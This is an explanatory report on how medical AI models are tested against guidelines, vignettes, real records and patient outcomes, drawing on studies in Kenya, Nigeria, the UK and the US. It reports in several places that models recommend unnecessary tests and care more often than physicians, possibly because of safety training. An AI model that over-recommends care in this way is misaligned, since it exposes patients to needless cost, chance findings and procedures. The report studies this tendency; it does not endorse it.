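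Some guidelines contain plain mistakes. May's study used two language models to look for errors in 28 cancer and blood disease guidelines updated in 2025. Specialists checked what the models flagged and found problems with the content in most of the guidelines, though none that posed an immediate danger to life. One guideline had an error in the Sokal score, a formula for estimating risk in chronic myeloid leukemia. The error could place a high-risk patient in the low-risk group, and a test built from that guideline would mark the correct calculation as wrong.

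### Justified departure or error?

Departing from a guideline is justified when newer evidence or a fact about the patient changes the balance of benefit and harm behind the recommendation, or when the patient understands the choice and declines the treatment. Without such a reason, it is an error.

Suppose the 79-year-old woman has advanced nerve damage in her feet, and the reference answer for her osteoporosis is weight-bearing exercise. One model's answer leaves out exercise because it misses the osteoporosis. Another answer accounts for the nerve damage and suggests seated exercises. Both score zero, while a third answer that recommends long walks without accounting for the nerve damage gets full marks.

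Patients' wishes raise the same difficulty. *Reducing prescribing cascades* describes a woman of 70 who takes 14 prescription drugs and four supplements and would prefer fewer. If a doctor stops a drug that does little for her, a test based on the guideline for one of her diseases could count this as an omission. Treadwell (2015), in *Coping with complexity*, warns that current guidelines may lead family doctors to overtreat patients with several illnesses and overlook what they want. Seven of the nine guidelines that Boyd and colleagues reviewed mentioned preferences, but often without explaining how a doctor should act on them. A model that converts such a guideline into test cases has little information about how a patient's preferences should change the correct answer.

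A model can produce a plausible reason for almost any omission, so a grader should accept a departure from the guideline only when the facts in the vignette support the model's reason.

### Thirty cancer patients and two standards

Tumor boards often make these judgments for cancer patients. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared one German board's decisions with GPT-5.4's recommendations. The researchers wrote vignettes from the records of 30 patients who had undergone surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach or bowel. The model had the guidelines but no internet access. It answered each case three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

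GPT-5.4 fully matched the German guideline in 21 of the 30 cases, and so did the board. But they did not match it in the same 21:

| | Board matched the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 matched the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 departed from it | 4 | 5 |

For the nine patients in the right-hand column, the board's decision differed from the guideline. GPT-5.4 followed the guideline for four of them. A test based on the guideline would mark those four answers right, but a test based on the board's decisions would mark them wrong.

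The study can't show which standard was better for these patients, because it did not track their outcomes. The board may have had good reasons for departing from the guideline that the model was not given. For 21 of the 30 patients, the study's data contained no information about other illnesses. Some of the departures may equally have been mistakes.

Krollmann and colleagues classed five of the model's nine departures as major, meaning that they changed the main treatment plan, and four as minor, such as a different length of treatment. Only one major departure concerned a patient for whom the board had followed the guideline. The other four were all among the five patients for whom the board had departed from it too. The researchers suggest that these were difficult cases in which the guideline left room for judgment. That is plausible, but if the model and the board had each departed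 in 30% of cases independently, they would still have been expected to overlap in

30 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 cases.

With so few patients, the difference between 2.7 and five could be due to chance.

The individual answers better support the researchers' view. Of the 90 answers, 14 contained a major departure from the guideline. In six of these, the model recommended further treatment after surgery where the guideline made it optional or allowed doctors to monitor the patient instead. In four others, the model left out such treatment for patients whose risk called for it, which is much harder to defend, but a simple count of mismatches does not distinguish the two groups.

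### Should patients' outcomes replace the guideline?

Kaul and Khurshid argue that tests of medical AI should rely much less on guidelines and doctors' opinions and much more on what happened to patients after treatment. They examined 789 studies that tested language models on treatment decisions and found that 88.9% used guidelines or human opinion as the standard. Among 4,609 clinical evaluations of all kinds, only 16 were reusable tests of treatment based on real outcomes.

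The main example comes from a published case report about an 87-year-old woman with heart disease. She took five drugs and often missed doses. Her ankles were swollen, she was unsteady on her feet, and a scan showed that her heart had weakened. Her physician recognized a prescribing cascade, in which doctors mistake a drug's side effect for a new illness and treat it with another drug. The diltiazem she took for her heart was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was worsening her low potassium.

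The physician replaced diltiazem with losartan, reduced the furosemide and switched another drug from two doses a day to one, and the treatment succeeded. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service that bases its answers on published sources, recommended more furosemide and two additional kinds of drug. Two versions of ChatGPT for medical professionals also missed the cascade, although they recognized that her missed doses mattered.

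The example shows that an answer can follow heart failure guidelines and still overlook the cause of the patient's symptoms, but it doesn't show that the guidelines were at fault. Guidelines also advise against diltiazem for patients whose hearts have weakened this much, so part of the physician's plan was standard care. OpenEvidence suggested adding drugs that have reduced deaths in large trials. The patient already missed doses and might not have taken them, and nobody knows how she would have done on that plan.

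That last point is also the main difficulty with using outcomes as the answer key. A patient may recover despite a bad decision or die after a good one. Comparing thousands of records helps, but doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so an effective drug can appear to increase deaths. Some benefits also take years to appear, so the effect of a statin may not be measurable until long after the model that recommended it has gone out of use.

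Kaul and Khurshid accept much of this. They propose a gradual change and concede that most collections of medical records are not ready for large-scale training. To avoid misleading comparisons, they suggest testing whether models can predict the results of completed randomized trials. This would work best for treatments with many trials, where guidelines are also most reliable. It would help less with the many recommendations that lack good trials, or with an 87-year-old whom most trials would have excluded. For now, guidelines remain a usable minimum standard, so a model's answer should have to include a reason if it departs from a strong, well-supported recommendation.

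### When a longer list of tests scores better

Models often recommend more care than physicians do. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five models whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. They counted missed care and unnecessary care separately. The most accurate model, GPT-4o, did slightly better overall than the physicians (91.7% compared with 90.5%), but most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians.

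The tendency often grew when the researchers reworded the cases, for example by making a patient sound more emotional. The models are old. The comparison also slightly favors the physicians, because each physician's own vote counted toward the reference answer, which was the majority vote of three physicians.

*Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, an older test on the records of 100 real hospital admissions, found a similar pattern in one of two models. Clinicians ordered an average of 1.41 imaging studies per patient, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 1.83 and Llama 3 ordered 1.54, though the difference between Llama 3 and the clinicians could be due to chance. *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models* also reports that answers about high blood pressure leaned toward caution, and suggests that safety training may be the cause.

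Many vignette tests would not detect this excess, and some reward it. Suppose a patient needs two tests out of a possible ten, and the rubric gives one point for each of the two. A model that orders all ten gets full marks. If the rubric also subtracted a quarter of a point for each unnecessary test, that model would score

2 − (8 × 0.25) = 0.

The size of the penalty should depend on the test. An extra blood count does little harm, but an unneeded biopsy can injure the patient, and a chance finding on a scan can lead to unnecessary surgery.

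### How to give credit for a justified departure

Test makers could write vignettes in pairs that differ by one fact. In one version, a woman with osteoporosis has healthy feet and should do weight-bearing exercise. In the other, she has advanced nerve damage and needs a safer alternative. A model would earn credit only if it got both right. A model that always followed the osteoporosis guideline would answer half the vignettes correctly but earn no credit, as would a model that never recommended the exercise. The same method works for a patient who accepts a treatment in one version and refuses it in the other.

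The rules for credit could also depend on the strength of the recommendation, which Tan and colleagues already record in CPGBench. An answer that departs from a strong recommendation would need a reason from the vignette. If the recommendation is weak, the grader could accept an answer that follows it or departs from it, as long as the answer takes the patient's wishes into account.

For patients with several diseases, a grader can score the whole treatment plan. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025) measures how many of the patient's clinical goals a plan meets and the medication burden it creates. A plan that met the same goals with 8 drugs instead of 12 would score better. The best models in the study addressed every goal, but their advice was still incomplete.

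*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) departs further from the guideline by judging a choice of preventive services on the years of life it would be expected to add. The models mostly shared physicians' priorities, including their neglect of valuable lifestyle services. Some models gained more expected years per choice than the physicians did, but none came close to the best possible selection. A test of agreement with physicians could not have revealed either result. However, the expected gains are estimates, and a patient may reasonably prefer fewer pills to a slightly longer life.

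## Do good vignette results carry over to real patients?

So far, good vignette results have carried over more clearly to clinicians' notes than to their patients' health. The fullest evidence comes from Kenyan primary care, where researchers compared models with doctors on local vignettes, checked records of real visits for errors, and ran a randomized trial that followed patients for two weeks. The nine physicians in the BMJ study also wrote better plans with AI advice, but the cases were all invented.

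The three Kenyan studies differ in their models and clinicians, so they do not follow one system from paper to clinic:

| Study | Main research partners | Models | Clinicians | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local vignettes | KEMRI-Wellcome Trust, PATH, University of Birmingham | GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma | 51 medical graduates | Written advice |
| Quality improvement | Penda Health, OpenAI | GPT-4o | 106 clinicians | Records of visits |
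| Randomized trial | KEMRI-Wellcome Trust, Penda Health, PATH, University of Birmingham | GPT-4o | 103 clinical officers | Patients' health over 14 days |

KEMRI-Wellcome Trust is a Kenyan research program, PATH is a global health nonprofit, and Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine.

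### Models against doctors on local cases

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used cases that nurses in three Kenyan counties had written to reflect their own work. Doctors answered them by hand in a workshop, and more than half of these doctors had less than a year's experience. Five models answered the same 507 cases in mid-2025. Six family physicians then scored the answers from 1 to 5 in 11 areas, without knowing who had written them. A higher score is better in every row:

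| Area | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Avoiding critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Limiting the severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Avoiding unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

But the doctors and the models had different tasks. The researchers asked the doctors to write what they would tell a nurse, and the median answer was 100 words. They told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines where appropriate, and the median answer ranged from 377 to 1,015 words, depending on the model. A doctor who assumed that the nurse already knew how to mix rehydration salts could lose points for leaving out the instructions.

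The physicians who scored the answers also disagreed with each other often. Their weighted kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers, depending on the area, and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5, so the models' low kappas partly reflect their uniformly high scores. Random disagreement is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a point over 507 cases, but the different instructions could explain some of it. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that some low scores may reflect sensible decisions by doctors used to scarce drugs and tests.

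Advice can also match a guideline and still be dangerous. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when 16 Kenyan clinics were using an earlier tool. Its guidance on managing the patient matched local guidelines in 1,455 of them (99%), but 115 (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation. At least

1,455 + 115 − 1,469 = 101

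records must therefore have contained both. Clinicians carried 67 of the harmful recommendations into their final notes. In another 118 cases, the final notes no longer contained a risk that had been present in the clinician's first version.

### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given about half its clinicians access to AI Consult, a tool that reads the electronic record as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green light if it finds no problem and a yellow one for a moderate concern. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then ignore the advice. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

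A panel of 108 physicians selected by OpenAI rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

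The tool had less effect when Penda simply switched it on. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians, tracked how often they left a red alert unresolved, and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. A vignette score for GPT-4o would not measure this part of the result, which depended on how Penda's managers introduced the tool.

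The raters saw only the records, and AI Consult also changed how clinicians wrote them. By the end of the study, the median clinical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Errors of history-taking and examination fell the most, by 32%, but raters could not distinguish a clinician who never asked the right question from one who asked it and did not write down the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore be in documentation, although raters also found fewer inappropriate drugs. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29.

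Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group told callers they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those given drugs that raters judged inappropriate were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate drugs (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

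### The randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult affected patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

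The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which officers had the tool decided which events counted.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A value below 1 favors the tool, so the adjusted result leans toward a benefit, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

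The two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics, which can produce this kind of reversal. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. A made-up example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 fail (3%) | 40 of 1,000 fail (4%) |
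| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 fail (1%) | 60 of 3,000 fail (2%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 fail (2.5%) | 100 of 4,000 fail (2.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but appears to make no difference overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic with more failures. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, and the estimate favored the tool in 14 of the 16 real clinics. But the interval around the adjusted figure includes no effect and a slight increase in failures. In absolute terms, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

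Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. They attribute the imprecise result partly to a lower event rate than they expected, but the rate without the tool was almost exactly the 2% they had assumed. The bigger problem was that they had counted on the tool to halve the failures. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would need about

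1.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.02 − 0.015)² ≈ 16,000

patients in each group, or 32,000 in total. The factor of 1.5 comes from the trial's own plan and allows for the similarity between patients of the same officer. Penda's clinics recorded almost 88,000 visits in 11 weeks during the earlier study, so a trial of that size is conceivable, but researchers would have to enroll and phone every patient. For rare events such as death or hospital admission, simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

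### Could two weeks show a benefit?

A two-week follow-up can catch a missed pneumonia that gets worse, but it is too short to show whether better treatment of high blood pressure prevents a stroke. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up under almost any treatment. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with leading her to an infant's heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If the baby had gone home undiagnosed and seemed well two weeks later, the trial might not have counted a failure. This is only one case, so it can't show that AI Consult helps patients on average.

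Physicians who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71) when the officer had the tool. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care. However, the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the better plans may partly be the model's own text. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, the treatment of high blood pressure or the management of malnutrition, although some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by an average of 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

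Officers often did not act on GPT-4o's advice, which seems to have been a bigger obstacle than bad advice. Physicians judged 91.8% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert responses to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these visits and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably give better advice, but that would help only if officers acted on it.

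### Reviewers of notes and doctors in the room

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether better notes mean better care. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. The researchers do not name the model. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

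The health workers said the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the on-site physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64.2% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The feedback also slightly reduced the number of plans with a missing drug and slightly increased the number of useless tests.

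For 59 patients, academic physicians reviewed the notes as well, without having met the patient. Two of them rated each case. They were much more positive about the feedback:

| Plans with any error, 59 patients | Before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians | 63.4% | −15.8 points |
| On-site physicians | 93.2% | −3.6 points (could be chance) |

Kappa shows how far the on-site physician agreed with each of the two academic reviewers:

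| Judgment | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the plan cause short-term harm? | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Would it risk long-term harm? | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Which version was better? | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Would it cause a severe loss of healthy life? | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The physicians agreed on short-term harm hardly more often than they would have by chance. The 59 cases may exaggerate the disagreement, because the researchers chose cases where the on-site physicians' ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot. A second opinion on such cases will tend to be less extreme, even if both physicians are equally good judges.

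Much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In a sample response about a patient who had come in with a painful leg, the model advised the health worker to recheck a blood pressure of 163/107 and treat it if it stayed high. The prompt had told the model to give high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. The academic physicians rated such advice more highly than the on-site physicians did. They had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the patients would take the drugs or benefit from them.

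Laboratory tests offered a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including those whom the physician had not planned to test. This table shows how many of the patients with a positive result would have been tested under each plan:

| Condition | Positive results | Health worker alone | Health worker with feedback | On-site physician |
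|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The feedback led health workers to order 27 more anemia tests, but only one was for a patient known to have anemia. It barely changed how many sick patients they would have found, which supports the on-site physicians' unenthusiastic assessment. But the physicians' plans would have missed 45 of the 49 patients with anemia, so agreement with them is not a reliable standard of good care either.

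The health workers also did little to filter the advice. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. They found that 53% of the recommendations would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Among the recommendations that health workers followed, the figures were 58% and 35%. When the researchers gave the advising model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

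These results weaken the case for judging a tool by its users' notes, as the Penda raters did. They don't show that AI Consult changed only the notes, since the tools, clinics and health workers were different. In Nigeria, the health workers' plans never affected treatment, so the study can't show whether patients would have done better or worse.

### When patients have to supply the facts

A person at home has to decide what to tell the model and then what to do with its reply. Giving a model a finished vignette tests neither step. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost in these steps. In late 2024, they gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command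 R+. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

When the models were given the full scenario, their answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, that fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model. The participants' own final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. So participants lost some of the benefit by leaving out necessary facts, and more by not picking up the relevant conditions in the model's replies.

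The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and more of it came out later in just seven of those. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at choosing among them. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

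Participants without a chatbot did better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of a correct answer. The groups did about equally well at choosing what kind of care to seek, with 43.0% correct overall. The models alone were correct 56.3% of the time on that question, so many people would have received the wrong advice even if the conversation had gone perfectly. This setup let the models ask questions, unlike the forced-letter prompt in the ChatGPT Health dispute, but the results were still poor.

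The models are old, and participants acting out a scenario may describe it less fully than people who feel the pain. The study is still the best evidence here that a model's own score can't replace a test with users. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

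### Simulated patients and real records

Testing with people is slow, so researchers often have a language model play the patient. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* describes CRAFT-MD, a framework by Johri and colleagues that uses such conversations to test whether a model can take a complete history and reach the right diagnosis. In *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, researchers applied the method to neurosurgery board questions, and diagnostic accuracy fell when the model had to obtain the facts by conversation. The 2026 results from MEGA-CDP and the simulated dental patients showed the same pattern with newer models.

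But simulated patients are easier to deal with than real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with GPT-4o, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the people had. For a given scenario and model, the simulated users were nearly always either all right or all wrong about the kind of care needed, while people's results varied. The simulated users' success at naming conditions did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. A poor score with simulated patients is therefore a useful warning, but a good score is weak evidence that a model can interview a real person.

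MIMIC-CDM, which Hager, Jungmann and colleagues published in 2024, uses real hospital records instead. It covers 2,400 patients with one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. The model starts with the patient's history and has to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. The open models of that time did significantly worse than physicians and often failed to follow the guidelines. Their answers also changed with the order of the information.

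Those models are obsolete, but the low scores on the laboratory reports in Med Evidence Bench suggest that real records remain difficult for models from 2026. Old records also lack results for any scan the treating doctors didn't order, so a model can't get those results even if the scan would have been a good idea.

### Google's clinic study

The MIMIC-CDM records came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Google later tested its medical chatbot AMIE with patients at a primary care practice there. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults typed their symptoms into a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one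 for safety reasons, but stepped in three times to clarify or correct something.

For the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, the researchers took each final diagnosis from the medical record eight weeks later. AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases, one of its first three in 75%, and one of its first seven in 90%. AMIE worked from facts the patients supplied themselves, so they seem to have fared better than the participants in the British study. AMIE was built to lead the interview and check its summary with the patient, and the patients were describing their own symptoms. They also did not have to act on its suggestions alone.

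The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE's answers were compared with a clinician's judgment. The clinicians had received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, which may have influenced their judgment. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, and patients had to use a computer rather than a phone.

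AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. The researchers put these plans and the clinicians' own into the same format to hide their origin, and physicians then compared them. The physicians found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, though a study of 98 patients could have missed a modest difference. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

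AMIE's plans may have suffered because models tend to recommend too many tests. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could also examine patients who came in and read their records, and they knew what the clinic could arrange. A vignette usually leaves out how long the patient would wait for a scan and whether they can take time off work for it, so a plan can match the guideline in every detail and still be of little use to the patient.

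## What should a hospital know before relying on such a test?

A good vignette score can be a reason to test a product further, but it can't show that the product is safe for the hospital's own patients. A doctor who misremembers a dose endangers only that doctor's patients, while a hospital-wide system with the same error may repeat it for every patient who needs the drug until someone notices. Omissions are especially hard to notice, because a plan that leaves out an essential blood test can look as complete as one that includes it.

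### How often could the advice cause severe harm?

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test around this question. From 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient, they selected 100 cases across ten specialties and changed enough details to protect the patients' identities. Physicians then chose ten variants of each case that should not change the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, bringing the total to 1,100 cases.

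Eight language models suggested actions for each case, both good and bad. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that taking it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave a 9 to an action that was left out or a 1 to an action that was taken.

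In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's published sample answer is to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. The sample answer from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro is to give the dose more slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction.

The researchers tested 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

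These rates don't predict how many patients would be injured, because they assume that a clinician follows the advice exactly and adds nothing. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. However, the rubric might not include harmful advice that none of the eight models had suggested. Most of the cases involved outpatients with puzzling but non-urgent problems, so the rates may be quite different on a hospital ward.

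The physicians rated medical harm but not cost. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as physicians' choices. A hospital that picks the system with the fewest omissions should also check how many unnecessary tests it recommends.

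### Will clinicians catch the errors?

In its 2024 policy, the federation of US state medical boards says that doctors should be accountable for any harm from their use of AI (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). The federation also acknowledges that a doctor may be unable to explain how the software reached its answer. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well doctors can check such answers.

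In a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each physician then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. Half the physicians received accurate suggestions throughout, while the other half received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. One flawed suggestion diagnosed the wrong muscle-weakening disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. Physicians given accurate advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, according to *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026).

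The effect on the three flawed cases was probably larger than the averages suggest. If the second group did as well as the first on its three accurate cases, its average on the flawed ones was

2 × 73.3% − 84.9% = 61.7%,

or about 23 points lower. This assumes that the flawed cases were no harder than the others. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study of 457 US clinicians, whose accuracy on cases of acute respiratory failure fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased AI. That system analyzed X-rays and was not a language model.

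Physicians do not always stop trusting a mistaken AI after seeing how their patients fare. *Doctors kept trusting mistaken AI suggestions despite data on recovery* (Khusainov, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an unproven drug. An AI first classified each patient as more or less likely to respond, and the physicians later learned whether the patient had recovered. They often followed the AI's incorrect classification even when the results contradicted it. In one experiment, they failed to recognize that the drug did not work.

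Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, however, reports that physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when a model gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% with correct advice and fell by about 21% with incorrect advice. The studies' tasks differ too much to show why some physicians were misled and others weren't.

A hospital may not be able to count on an "AI-generated" label to make doctors check advice more closely. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study from October 2026 in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a specialist's and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed it came from. Their equal trust is sensible if the advice is equally good.

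Doctors also reject or overlook good advice, as the Kenyan clinical officers did with many of AI Consult's red alerts. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases. Physicians did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still worse than leading models alone. When they used the model, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case with it, and they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved. The physicians and the model therefore made different mistakes, but adding everything would also mean accepting the model's bad suggestions.

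A vignette score for the model alone doesn't show how staff respond to its advice, so a hospital needs to measure how often its staff accept wrong advice and how often they ignore correct advice.

### What 200 correct answers can prove

Suppose a product makes no serious error in 200 vignettes. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no errors is

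(1 − p)²⁰⁰.

At a rate of 1.5%, this probability is about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so 1.5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A convenient approximation for a test with no errors is

upper limit ≈ 3 / number of cases.

A perfect result on the 200 cases therefore can't rule out as many as 15 serious errors a day at a hospital that uses the product 1,000 times daily, though the real number might be zero. If there were 15 and clinicians caught two thirds of them, five a day would reach patients. To bring the limit down to one error in 1,000 uses, the hospital would need to test about 3,000 cases and find no serious errors. One serious error in the original 200 cases would raise the limit from 1.5% to about 2.4%.

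Even the limit of 1.5% depends on the vignettes resembling the hospital's patients. Suppose a product makes serious errors for 0.1% of ordinary patients and 10% of patients with several illnesses. A test of 200 ordinary patients would probably find nothing, since the chance of a clean result is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. If 30% of the hospital's patients have several illnesses, the actual error rate would be

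0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.07%,

or about 31 errors a day, twice the supposed maximum.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which vignettes from the same guideline often are not. The usual correction is

effective number of cases = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

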